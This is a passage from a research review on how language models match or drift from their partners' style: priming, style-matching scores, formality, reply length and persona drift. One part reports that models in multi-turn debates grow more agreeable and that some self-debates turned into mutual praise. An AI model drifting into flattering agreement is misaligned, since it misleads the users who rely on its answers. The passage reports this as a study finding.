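Completions that matched the prime's structure also shared more words with it and were closer to it in meaning. In the hand-labelled sample, word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the prime and completion combined) after unrelated primes averaged 0.11 for matching completions and 0.08 for others. After coherent primes, the averages were 0.21 and 0.11. Similarity in meaning, measured with a sentence-embedding model on a scale where 1 is identical, was 0.34 for matching completions and 0.27 for others after unrelated primes, and 0.44 and 0.37 after coherent ones. The full set showed the same pattern in all seven models.

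Some of this extra overlap follows directly from the structure. A completion in the prepositional form needs a word such as "to", which the prime may also contain, while a non-dative completion often needs no such word. Pucci and colleagues therefore report an association between structural priming and repetition, and do not claim that the priming causes the repetition. This overlap also means that word and syntax scores are not independent evidence of entrainment in dialogue.

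### Residual activation and error-driven learning

Structural priming in people has two main explanations. The first is residual activation, described by Pickering and Garrod, in which a recently met structure stays active for a while. The second is error-driven learning, in which people constantly predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations when they are wrong. Error-driven learning predicts the inverse frequency effect because a more surprising structure causes a larger adjustment, while simple residual activation does not predict it. Both processes may contribute to priming.

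A chat model's weights do not change while it is in use, so a prime leaves no lasting change and affects the model only while it is in the context. Residual activation has a fairly direct counterpart in these models, because processing the prime leaves information in their internal activations that shifts later predictions. A counterpart to error-driven learning would require the model's computation to imitate a weight update, with a larger shift after a more surprising prime.

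Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, tested how much the simpler account can explain. They gave three Llama models prime sentences with a known verb and structure, and recorded the internal activations at the verb of the next sentence. They averaged these activations into a steering vector, a list of numbers, and added it to the models' activations at the verb of a new sentence, without the primes. In the middle and later layers, this was enough to produce priming. Vectors from prepositional primes made the prepositional form more likely for all 22 target verbs, and vectors from double-object primes made it less likely.

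The vectors also contained the prime verb's bias, meaning how strongly that verb favours one form. Zhou and colleagues found the direction in the vectors that corresponded to this bias and changed it. Reversing the bias also reversed its relationship with the model's later preferences, and giving all verbs the same bias removed the differences between verbs. The models therefore use the information about bias that they store.

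However, the unedited vectors did not produce the inverse frequency effect, which predicts that prepositional primes shift the model more when their verbs favour the double object. Instead, the shift towards the prepositional form was larger when the prime verbs favoured that form. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found the inverse frequency effect with primes given as ordinary text. Adding a fixed vector therefore reproduces something like residual activation, but not every effect of a real prime.

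The missing part may be an error-driven process. The vectors contained information about the mismatch between the verb's bias and the prime's structure. Editing that information shifted the model's preferences in the predicted way, but adding an unedited vector did not. Zhou and colleagues took activations only at the verb, before the sentence reveals its structure, so vectors from a later position might capture more. Jumelet and colleagues mention another possibility, that a model could have learned the inverse frequency effect from human writing, which already contains it.

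The difference matters for a persona test because, if surprise increases priming, a visitor with an unusual writing style could influence the museum guide more than a visitor with an ordinary one, even if both use their favourite structures equally often. On either account, a message has no direct effect once it drops out of the context, but it could still have an indirect effect if the guide's own replies have adopted its structure and remain in the context.

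### From single sentences to a chat

These experiments establish that context can change a model's syntax even when topic and vocabulary cannot easily explain the change. They do not predict how large the change would be in a long dialogue, since nearly all of them use one or a few isolated sentences and none gives the model a persona to maintain. In GPT-2, priming weakened with distance and strengthened with repetition, and real conversations involve a lot of both.

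Most of the models had also only been pretrained. Eberstadt found that, in recorded dialogues, instruction-tuned models showed a smaller partner-specific increment in rule reuse than base models, so results from base models may overstate priming in chat models. Jumelet and colleagues tested both kinds but consider their sample too small to compare them.

Datives are not ideal for studying personas either, partly because they are rare. Even after a matching prime and with a dative verb already in place, the base models wrote a dative in only about a third of completions or fewer, so counting them in ordinary chat would require a very large number of replies. A museum guide also sounds equally formal saying "gave the museum the jar" or "gave the jar to the museum". The choice between active and passive, or between full sentences and fragments, is more likely to affect whether the guide still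 sounds like the persona.

A priming test for chat could give the model a fixed instruction to play a museum guide and script the visitor's messages in two versions, one mostly in active sentences and one mostly in passive. The researcher would count both structures in the guide's replies. Adding neutral exchanges before the final question would show how quickly the effect fades. Moving the same sentences from the visitor's messages into a pasted museum leaflet would show whether the effect depends on the sentences coming from the conversation partner.

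## Measuring function words, register and reply length

To measure style beyond nouns and the choice between active and passive, researchers often count function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, which people use in conversations on any topic and mostly without noticing. They also measure reply length and register, which here means how formal a text is. A model can score high or low on any of these measures without reacting to its partner.

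### The style-matching score

The usual measure for function words is the style-matching score, or LSM (language style matching). It compares the rates, a and b, at which two speakers use one class of words:

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Suppose prepositions make up 12% of a visitor's words and 8% of the guide's. The difference is 4 and the sum is 20, so the score is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80. Equal rates score 1, and a class that only one speaker uses scores 0. Researchers usually average the scores for eight or nine classes. Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker introduced the algorithm in 2010 in a study of 70 small groups, where its scores predicted the groups' cohesiveness.

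The formula also works for length. If the visitor writes 12 words and the guide replies with 60, the score is 1 − 48/72, or 0.33.

Swapping a and b leaves the score unchanged, so it can't show which speaker changed. If prepositions make up 12% of the visitor's words and 8% of the guide's, the score is 0.80 whether the visitor's rate rose from 8%, the guide's fell from 12%, or neither changed.

The score also mixes adaptation with each speaker's usual rate. A guide that uses 11% prepositions with everyone scores 0.96 with this visitor. A guide that normally uses 4% and doubles its rate to 8% scores only 0.80, although it adapted. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025), in *Coordinating Chaos*, review 25 measures and class this one as a measure of proximity, meaning how close two speakers are. They distinguish proximity from synchrony, in which speakers depart from their own baselines together,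 and note that the two can be inversely related. The same doubt applies to research on people. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* points out that people who match and like each other may have been similar before they met.

A guide that never adapts should score about as well with unrelated visitors as with the visitors it spoke to, so comparing the two scores helps. *Introducing rLSM* (Müller-Frommeyer, Frommeyer and Kauffeld, 2018) presents a turn-by-turn version of the score for conversations, but it still needs this baseline. Litterer and colleagues class that version as a measure of proximity too.

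The same difference in rates also lowers the score more when a word class is rare. Rates of 5% and 1% score 0.33, while rates of 12% and 8% score 0.80. If neither speaker uses a class, the formula divides zero by zero, so LIWC's *Understanding and Using LSM* adds 0.0001 to the denominator, which makes the score 1. In short turns, much of the average can therefore come from word classes that neither speaker used.

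### Sixteen models in human dialogues

Blevins and colleagues used the score in their turn-replacement study, in which a model takes over one speaker in a recorded dialogue. They tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion. The dialogues were 707 conversations from DailyDialog, 1,000 from film scripts and 1,000 from interviews on the US radio network NPR.

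They compared each reply with the partner's preceding turn on four features. They scored reply length and function words with the style-matching formula, averaging the function-word score over nine LIWC classes. The other two features are the overlap in proper nouns and "token novelty", the share of the reply's words that are not in the partner's turn. The formula printed for token novelty gives the share of words that *are* in the partner's turn, but the published figures seem to follow the definition, since random turns score higher than genuine human replies.

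The table covers 48 settings, each pairing one of 16 models with one of three collections. It shows the share of settings in which the model converged significantly more than each baseline.

| Feature | More than a random turn | More than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 81.3% | 62.5% |
| Function words, average | 91.7% | Not given |
| Function words, single classes | 37.5–87.5% | 10.4–56.3% |
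| Proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Token novelty | 85.4% | 79.2% |

Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than pretrained ones, except on proper nouns. The next table shows the DailyDialog scores. Each model column is an average over eight models, and lower novelty means more convergence.

| Feature | Random turn | Human reply | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 0.663 | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.678 |
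| Function words | 0.505 | 0.538 | 0.574 | 0.533 |
| Proper nouns | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Token novelty | 0.789 | 0.757 | 0.673 | 0.733 |

Blevins and colleagues also say that larger models converge less, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlations between model size and convergence are all negative, but none is statistically significant.

The length results are the least reliable because model replies were capped at 40 tokens, while turns in the radio interviews averaged 48. If an interviewer asks a 30-token question and the real guest answers with 90 tokens, the guest scores 0.50. A model cut off at 40 tokens on the same question scores 0.86, even if it would have written another 200.

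The published tables also appear to contain an error. For each of the sixteen models, the length score for the radio interviews is identical to the one for the film scripts, to five decimal places. In the tables, every model exceeds the human level in the interviews, and these results make up 16 of the 30 settings behind the 62.5% figure. Those 16 are doubtful until someone recomputes them.

Some evidence suggests that the models also imitated the person they replaced. Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns, three by the partner and two by the replaced speaker. On most features, the reply tended to resemble the replaced speaker's turns more than the partner's, as the real person's reply did. Blevins and colleagues take this as a sign that models distinguish between the two roles. Some of the similarity to the partner could also come from continuing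 the style of a speaker who had already adapted to the partner.

### When overuse looks like a failure to adapt

A model's general habits can raise or lower its style-matching score. Suppose partners use a conjunction in 40% of their turns. A model that never uses conjunctions scores 1 after the turns without one and 0 after the rest, so it averages 0.60. A model that uses one in every reply scores 0 after the turns without one and at most 1 after the rest, so it averages at most 0.40. The first model seems to converge more, although neither has reacted to its partner.

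Something like this happened with the largest Gemma model, whose instruction-tuned version scored 0.41 for conjunctions in DailyDialog, compared with 0.50 for people and 0.54 for the pretrained version. Blevins and colleagues found that the tuned model used more conjunctions than the person in 47% of replies, and more than the pretrained model in 59%. People used a conjunction in only 39% of their replies. In one dialogue, a shop assistant says where the medicine is. The pretrained model answers "Thank you", while the tuned model answers "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The "And" lowers the tuned model's conjunction score for that reply from 1 to 0.

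Underuse can look like over-convergence in the same way. Pretrained models scored about 0.70 for quantifiers such as "some", well above the human 0.59. Only 27% of the human texts that Blevins and colleagues checked contained a quantifier, so a model that never used one would score about 0.73. The largest pretrained Llama model used quantifiers less than people did, by similar margins whether or not the partner had just used one, which suggests that it underuses them generally rather than in response to its partner.

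The random baseline doesn't correct for such habits, because it replaces the model's reply with a random human turn. A better baseline would keep the model's reply and replace the partner's turn, so that the model's habits affect both scores equally. It would also help to report how often the model uses each word class after turns that contain it and after turns that don't, since the coordination score is based on this comparison.

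However, the weaker convergence of instruction-tuned models is probably not just an artefact. Eberstadt did compare the same models' DailyDialog replies with unrelated partner turns. The replies shared more grammar rules with the actual partner's turns than with unrelated ones, but this difference was smaller after instruction tuning.

### Style matching in chatbot logs

In *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that chat models match style less than people do. They took 29,037 English conversations from WildChat and 23,411 from LMSYS, another collection of chatbot logs, and pooled each speaker's words over the whole conversation. Mean style-matching scores in LMSYS ranged from 0.63 for a Llama model to 0.72 for Claude 2. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both averaged 0.68. According to LIWC's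 guidance, most human conversations score between 0.83 and 0.94.

That range is a poor baseline for chatbot logs. People in DailyDialog average 0.54 by the turn-by-turn method because single turns are so short. Even whole conversations between people can fall below the range. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of German counselling, reports a median of 0.79 for 124 real exchanges between counsellors and clients. Someone who pastes in code or asks for a story also gives a chatbot little reason to match their pronouns. Chatbots score low by LIWC's standard, but this doesn't show that a person in the chatbot's place would have matched better.

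Whether a study compares single turns or whole conversations can change which class seems to match best. Negations scored highest of any class in DailyDialog, probably because most pairs of turns contained none. They generally scored lowest in the pooled logs, where both sides usually use a few.

Durandard and colleagues also tried to raise the score of Llama 3 8B. Its average was 0.64 without intervention, 0.67 when they gave it a persona with traits such as empathy, and 0.71 when they made underused classes of function words more probable during generation. Because changing the persona can change the score, a persona test should compare partners under the same persona instruction.

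### Formality and other measures of register

Function words don't measure formality directly, and people can match one more closely while matching the other less. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) found that longer-standing members of Reddit communities matched others' function words more but their formality less. A test of the museum guide therefore needs a separate measure of register.

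Formality indices are the simplest measures of register. A well-known one, by Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele, adds up the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, then adds 100 and halves the result. The guide's casual reply, "the big jar is for wine, i show it on every tour", scores 62.5. The sentence "I should add that I do not work in this museum; I am only a visitor, like you" scores 33, although most readers would call it more formal. The second sentence needs more pronouns and verbs because it is about the speaker rather than a jar, so its lower score reflects its topic rather than its register.

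Other indices use vocabulary. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures formality with six components, including words of Latin origin, which are common in formal English but also in technical subjects. A guide who moves from opening hours to ritual and sculpture will use more of these words even if the register stays the same. On these measures, models wrote most formally in a school context and least formally in a vlog. With no context given, their writing resembled the school and news versions. A model with a casual persona could therefore become more formal by returning to its default style, whatever its partner wrote.

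The linguist Douglas Biber's method counts dozens of features, such as contractions, passives and second-person pronouns, and finds groups that tend to occur together. One group separates conversation from dense informational writing, and another picks out narrative. The method describes register more fully than a single index does, but it needs more text than one short reply. Topic also affects the results, since a guide who tells the story of a shipwreck will use the past tense and look more narrative.

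Classifiers trained on labelled examples of register can recognise slang or missing punctuation that an index ignores. But if most of the formal examples are business letters, a classifier may learn that words like "invoice" are formal. Style embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers meant to capture how it is written, may also confuse topic with style. *Mind the Style* (2026) used them alongside message length and LIWC counts to compare people's chats with two versions of a chatbot, which at least shows whether the measures agree.

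Researchers also use language models to rate formality. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate texts from 0 to 1 and compared its ratings with people's. The correlation was 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. With only 30 texts per language, the true correlation in Russian could be close to zero. In English, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.81, only slightly higher than the correlation between the model's ratings and people's.

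Rating how well a reply *matches* the user's formality is harder. *LikeBench* (2025) gives its judge example replies to a user who has just watched a comedy and writes "lmao". The top-rated example uses "xD" and "tho", but it also jokes about particular scenes, so a judge could be rewarding humour or knowledge of the film. The rubric also gives low marks to stiff replies to casual users, so a model instructed to play a formal guide would score badly for keeping to its persona.

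Keeping the content fixed is the best protection against topic effects. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, defines register as what can vary while the content and the result of the task stay the same. Its casual setting requires at least two colloquial markers, such as "gonna" or "oh". Its consultative setting, between casual and formal, requires a collaborative phrase such as "your call". These markers are easy to check by hand. The benchmark counts only what the assistant tells the user, not an email it drafts for someone else. A museum test needs the same rule if visitors ask the guide to write things for them.

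Some evidence suggests that chat models follow a user's topic more closely than their style. In *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, Durandard and colleagues used embeddings of meaning and style to compare answers by people and models. Compared with the human answers, the models' answers were closer to the questions in meaning but less close in style. This fits models' default to a formal style, though style embeddings may partly reflect topic.

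### Reply length

Psychologists were studying whether people match the length of each other's utterances in 1973, according to *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (2011). Length is easy to count, but the style-matching formula is a weak way to test whether it adapts. A guide that always writes 60 words scores 0.33 when the visitor writes 12 words and 0.80 when the visitor writes 40, although the guide hasn't adapted in either case. A guide that always writes ten times as much as the visitor scores only 0.18, although the length of its replies depends entirely on the visitor's.

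A regression within each dialogue is stronger evidence:

ln(reply length) = dialogue's own constant + b × ln(length of partner's turn)

The constant accounts for the usual lengths in that dialogue, so b depends only on whether the model writes more than usual after the partner has done so. b is 0 for the guide that always writes 60 words and 1 for the guide that writes ten times as much as the visitor. If b is 0.3, a message twice as long goes with a reply about 23% longer.

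Without separate constants, a difference between conversations can look like adaptation, just as it can for nouns. Gao and colleagues tested for this by shuffling one speaker's turns within each dialogue. The shuffling significantly weakened the statistical link between a turn's length and the reply's length, both in US Supreme Court hearings and in discussions between Wikipedia editors. People therefore seem to respond to the length of individual turns.

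Even within a dialogue, a message may be longer because the user is asking for more. A visitor who writes "thanks" needs a shorter answer than one who asks about three jars. To control for this, the researcher can script a short and a long version of the same question. Any cap on reply length should be well above the model's normal replies, so that it has room to write longer ones, and the researcher should report how many replies reached the cap.

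Reply length affects every other metric too, as it did word overlap and shared grammar rules. Using rates instead of counts doesn't remove the problem. If a partner's preposition rate is 12%, a 12-word reply with one preposition (8.3%) scores 0.82, while a reply with none scores 0. Litterer and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which length alone changed the style-matching score by up to 0.15 for turns with about the same real coordination. That is several times the gap between human replies and random turns in DailyDialog.

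Researchers should therefore record the length of both turns in every exchange, even if they aren't studying length. They can then compare replies of similar length or include length in a regression. Litterer and colleagues recommend the regression that Xu and colleagues used for function words, partly because it controls for length.

### Why studies across cultures give a different picture

Two studies of users from different places report a more mixed pattern, in which models and users converge in some respects and diverge in others. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They computed style-matching scores for 112 LIWC categories, including emotion, time and function words. They grouped users by their birth country's ratings on six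 cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

Culture had little effect on how closely the two sides matched. The only significant difference was in words of obligation, such as "must" and "need", where scores were 0.16 higher for users from the most hierarchical countries than for users from the least hierarchical.

Chang and Wang also report that 59% of categories converged as conversations went on and 41% diverged. But they define convergence as a trend above the average for all categories, so a category could count as diverging even if matching rose, or as converging even if it fell. In a shorter version of the paper, they more accurately call the 41% "weaker convergence or divergence". The split can't show whether models and users grew more alike overall. Durandard and colleagues found no such increase in WildChat, where scores fell slightly after the first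 exchange and then stayed level.

To find out who adapted to whom, Chang and Wang used Granger tests, which check whether one speaker's past word use improves predictions of the other's. Depending on the cultural group, models followed users in 47–81% of categories, and users followed models in 18–46%. This fits the asymmetry Blevins found with the coordination score. The differences between cultural groups are harder to interpret, because tests reach significance more often with more data. A group with more conversations would therefore show more apparent adaptation in both directions, and Chang and Wang report this "reciprocal" pattern for several groups.

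*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports about 77% convergence in meaning and about 57% divergence in language. It also describes accommodation as "AI-led", which could mean either that the AI does most of the adapting or that users adapt to it.

The divergence figure and the result from Blevins and colleagues can both be correct, because a model can match its partner more closely than chance while the two drift apart. Suppose the similarity between a user and a model falls from 0.60 to 0.55 during a conversation, and unrelated speakers score 0.45. A study of change would report divergence, even though a study that used unrelated speakers as its baseline would report convergence. Blevins and colleagues measured similarity to the preceding turn, whereas the Chinese study tracked convergence over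 whole conversations.

The settings also differ. Blevins and colleagues asked models to continue short human dialogues and cut off each continuation at 40 tokens, while a chatbot answering a real user can write several formal paragraphs in reply to one line. Such a reply stays on the user's topic but doesn't match the user's style. This could explain why convergence is more common in meaning than in language, and it agrees with Durandard and colleagues' comparison of human and model answers.

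Language is a less likely explanation, because Blevins found that ChatGPT coordinated with its users in Chinese and seven other languages. But no study has applied all of these measures to the same conversations, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the users and how much from the methods.

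## Measuring change over the course of a dialogue

Anyone studying persona drift needs to know whether a model adapted in its first reply or gradually, which a single score for the whole conversation can't show. Some researchers measure how strongly a speaker responds to the partner's latest turn, and whether that response changes later in the dialogue. Others measure whether the two speakers' language becomes more alike. These are different findings, and the same dialogue can show both.

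### A steady response and growing similarity

Suppose a museum visitor alternates between short sentences, averaging 6 words, and longer ones, averaging 10. The table shows invented average sentence lengths for three guides, with the difference from the visitor's average in parentheses.

| Turn | Visitor | Responsive guide | Drifting guide | Guide that does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 20 (14) | 22 (16) | 22 (16) |
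| 2 | 10 | 24 (14) | 20 (10) | 24 (14) |
| 3 | 6 | 20 (14) | 18 (12) | 18 (12) |
| 4 | 10 | 24 (14) | 16 (6) | 20 (10) |
| 5 | 6 | 20 (14) | 14 (8) | 14 (8) |
| 6 | 10 | 24 (14) | 12 (2) | 16 (6) |

The responsive guide adds four words per sentence whenever the visitor does, then returns to its earlier length, so the gap between them never changes. The drifting guide's sentences get two words shorter each turn, whatever the visitor has just written. The guide that does both also shortens its sentences by two words per turn, but adds four words per sentence after each of the visitor's longer messages. It responds as strongly at the end as at the start, yet the gap shrinks from 16 words to 6.

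*Measuring Entrainment in Spontaneous Code-switched Speech* (2023), a study of people who switch between languages as they talk, tests for growing similarity by correlating the gap between speakers with the turn number. It tests for a turn-by-turn response by correlating each turn with the partner's adjacent turn. In the table, the turn-by-turn correlation is 1 for the responsive guide but only 0.29 for the guide that both drifts and responds, because the downward trend hides most of the response. The drifting guide gets −0.29, as if it were resisting the visitor. A regression that includes both the visitor's sentence length and the turn number avoids this problem and gives the same estimated response for both responsive guides.

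### Two studies of WildChat

Blevins tested whether coordination changes over the course of a conversation by calculating separate scores for each position in the WildChat conversations. Of the 32 combinations of side (two), kind of word (function words and nouns) and language (eight), ten showed a significant linear trend, but in no consistent direction. For instance, both sides' scores for function words rose in Russian and fell in Portuguese.

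Chance alone would produce only one or two significant trends among 32, so some of the changes are probably real. But they may not be changes in behaviour, because the scores for later positions come only from the longer conversations.

Chen and colleagues looked for growing similarity instead, in 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o. For each turn, they calculated the rates of ten classes of function words. They then compared each turn with the partner's previous turn and with a random one from another conversation, using the cosine similarity of the ten rates. For each side, they fitted this regression to ten positions:

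similarity = a + b × same conversation + c × turn + d × same conversation × turn + conversation's own constant

"Same conversation" is 1 for the real partner and 0 for the random one. Turn numbers are measured from their average, so b is the increment for the real partner over the random one at an average turn. The baseline for the random partner changes by c per turn, and the increment changes by d per turn.

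| | Users | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average increment (b) | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Change in baseline per turn (c) | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Change in increment per turn (d) | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

Only the users' increment showed a statistically significant change over time (p = 0.003), which implies a rise from about 0.02 to about 0.05 over the ten positions. GPT-4o's increment was larger but stayed level.

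These figures leave out GPT-4o's first reply, because there is no earlier reply to compare with the user's first message. The increment for that first reply was 0.171, about two and a half times the later average. Including it turns the model's flat trend into a significant decline of 0.005 per turn. That decline comes from one large drop after the first reply, rather than a gradual move away from the user's language.

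The growth on the users' side came entirely from second-person pronouns and first-person singular pronouns. Users wrote "I" less as conversations went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o's low rate. Chen and colleagues think this contributed to the convergence, although telephone callers in Switchboard also said "I" less over time. But a general decline in "I" should also bring users closer to GPT-4o's replies in other conversations, and the regression subtracts that effect. The growth must therefore have a cause specific to the conversation.

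That cause could be adaptation or a shared activity. In a role-play, for example, both sides may start to say "I" and "you" more often because the story calls for it. The random replies weren't matched on topic, so they don't rule this out. The increment grew fastest, by 0.008 per turn, in conversations that a keyword search could not classify, which included role-play and translation, and did not grow in conversations about coding. Chen and colleagues suggest that open-ended conversations leave users freer to change how they present themselves, but a shared activity could also explain this pattern.

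The users' growth was positive and significant in all ten sets of random draws. However, excluding the first position halved the estimate to 0.002 per turn, which was no longer significant, so much of the change may happen early.

The two WildChat studies don't necessarily conflict. If a user gradually stops writing "I", regardless of what the model has just written, the coordination score can stay at zero while the user and the model become more alike. The increment can detect that change if it brings the user closer specifically to this conversation's replies, but it can't show whether the user was responding to the latest one. Blevins also notes that steady coordination can add up to growing similarity, though the responsive guide shows that this happens only if part of each adjustment persists.

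Another difference is that Blevins tested for trends in the average over all classes of function words, which could hide a change in two kinds of pronoun. The conversations in Blevins's sample also had at most ten exchanges, while nearly all of those with GPT-4o had at least ten user messages.

### Rising alignment in simulated telephone calls

Alignment rises more clearly over a dialogue when a model produces both sides of it. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, compared 200 Switchboard calls with six sets of about 200 simulated calls. They matched each simulated call to a real one by topic and by the speakers' age, gender and education. They used the *ALIGN* software to score alignment in ten successive pairs of turns after the main topic came up, then compared the average scores of the first five pairs and the last five.

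| Source | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.80 → 0.83 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first prompt | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second prompt | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.84 → 0.86 |
| Vicuna | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| Wayfarer | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| People | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.57 → 0.55 |

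Alignment in structure and meaning rose in all four GPT-4 and Claude sets, while among people it stayed level or fell slightly. Shared vocabulary rose only for GPT-4 with the basic prompt, from 0.08 to 0.10. Because each call had only two sections, the study can't show whether the models' alignment would have kept rising or soon levelled off.

The study by Mayor and colleagues also can't show that the simulated speakers adapted to each other, because it had no baseline of unrelated speakers. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 opened 24% of its turns with "absolutely". A habit like that can make two speakers more alike without either adapting to the other. Mayor and colleagues consider such exaggerated agreement a likely cause of the rise in similarity.

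The contrast between models is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 and Claude produced one turn at a time, while Vicuna and Wayfarer wrote each whole call at once. The GPT-4 and Claude turns were also much longer, averaging 53 to 84 words, compared with 14 for people and under 20 for the other two models.

### When both speakers move toward a default

To tell whether two models adapted to each other or just returned to their usual style, a researcher needs to know how each model would have been writing by the end of a dialogue with a different partner.

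In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) estimated this by having models debate copies of themselves. In each debate, two speakers argued opposite sides of one of 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms, for 20 turns. The researchers compared these self-debates with debates between different models, for 17 pairings of seven models. They used an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic.

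All the self-debates on a topic began with the same opening message, but each model's replies then moved toward a different region. A model's last reply in a self-debate serves as its default for that topic. If two different models end up closer together than their defaults are, a return to those defaults can't explain the convergence.

If two models have defaults at 0 and 10 on a line and end a debate with each other at 3 and 8, the distance between them shrinks from 10 to 5, a contraction of 50%. The first model moves 30% of the way to its partner's default and the second 20%, so their "partnerward pull" is 0.3 and 0.2.

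Across the 17 pairings, the average contraction was 23.6%. It ranged from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart, to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The average pull was lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.27, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation itself, which Claude Haiku already did in its self-debates.

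However, the pull is probably too high. If two models had the same default, their endpoints would differ only by chance. A new reply from either model, unaffected by its partner, would be equally likely to fall nearer to either endpoint, so its expected pull would be 0.5 rather than 0. The real defaults did differ, which makes the bias smaller, but the study has no baseline for it. Contraction is a safer measure because chance affects both distances it compares.

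A self-debate isn't a neutral default either, because two copies of a model can reinforce each other's habits, as when GPT-4o mini's self-debates turned into mutual praise. With any other partner, such a model might be less extreme and therefore closer to most other models. To test this with pseudo-dyads, a researcher could compare the last replies of two models that debated each other with their last replies on the same topic against other opponents.

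Ko and Geiping also found that most of the models agreed more with the previous turn as the debates went on. An LLM judge's ratings of this agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 at the start to 0.69 at the end. Two models may therefore grow alike in tone because both become more agreeable, regardless of their partner.

### Three distances to track

The obvious default for a model with a persona is the same model without the persona instruction. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison. Seven models played eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user could not adapt to the model. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the model the same personality questions at each point. As the dialogues went on, the answers became less like the character's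 and more like those of the model without a persona.

A model's default style also depends on the preceding text. *Drift No More?* (2025) compares a model's predictions with those of a reference model that has the same conversation history. But that history includes the partner's messages, which may have changed the reference model's style too. To find out how the model writes without this partner, researchers need its replies at the same stage of another conversation on the same topic.

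Once the researcher knows a speaker's default, they can track the speaker's distance from its own first turns, from its partner and from that default. Suppose the guide starts at 70 on a formality scale, its partner is another model at 90, and both have a default of 50. The table shows how the guide's three distances change in four cases.

| What happens | To its own first turns | To the partner | To the default |
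|---|---|---|---|
| The guide adapts, moving to 80 | 0 → 10 | 20 → 10 | 20 → 30 |
| The guide slips back, moving to 60 | 0 → 10 | 20 → 30 | 20 → 10 |
| The partner adapts, moving to 80 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 10 | 20 → 20 |
| Both slip back, to 60 and 70 | 0 → 10 | 20 → 10 | 20 → 10 |

Measuring only the distance between the speakers would give the same result in three of the four cases. The distance to the guide's own first turns shows when only the partner changed, and the distance to the default shows whether the guide adapted or slipped back to the default.

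This works because the partner is more formal than the guide, while the default is less formal. If the partner started at 30, the default would lie between the two speakers, and a guide that moved to 60 would be closer to both, so we couldn't tell which one it was moving toward. The falling divergence between two styles that Kandra and colleagues report is ambiguous in the same way. It is therefore best to choose at least one partner whose style lies in the opposite direction from the default, or to script the partner's messages so that only the measured model's style can change.

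### Windows, missing turns and repetition loops

Each point on a curve of similarity over time needs enough text to limit noise. Half of the user messages in the GPT-4o conversations had 18 tokens or fewer, and in an 18-word message a single "I" is 5.6% of the words. This noise usually makes short turns look less alike, so if messages get longer as a conversation goes on, measured similarity can rise without any adaptation. Windows with equal numbers of words reduce this problem. Long windows can hide an early change, however, so it makes sense to report the first reply separately and use equal windows after it.

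Conversations that end early can also distort the measured change, because later positions include only the longer conversations. In one of the GPT-4 sets of simulated calls, 55 of 196 conversations had fewer than ten pairs of turns to score. In their study of sentence complexity, Wang and colleagues found that excluding shorter dialogues made convergence clearer in one collection but made it disappear in two others, including German chatbot dialogues. Researchers should repeat the analysis using only dialogues that reach the last position. Chen and colleagues found no link between a conversation's average similarity and its length (r = 0.011), but conversations with *rising* similarity could still last longer.

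Repetition loops can produce extreme similarity that has little to do with style. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025), two pretrained models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, answered each other 25 times from each of 50 opening sentences. In 35 of the 50 conversations, they ended up repeating the same or nearly the same text. Chat models can do something similar. In the debates, the overlap in word sequences between consecutive turns reached 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only about 0.2 for Claude and Grok.

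A fixed rule can find where a loop begins. Maiti and colleagues marked a conversation as looping when the distance between consecutive outputs stayed below a cutoff for three steps, and chose the cutoff by comparing the results with hand-labelled conversations. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of models that can listen and speak at once, scores repeated four-word sequences in windows of 32 words. It counts a loop only when the score is at least 0.30 in two consecutive windows, which keeps one repeated phrase from counting. A study of entrainment can then fit its trend to the turns before the loop and report separately how many dialogues looped.

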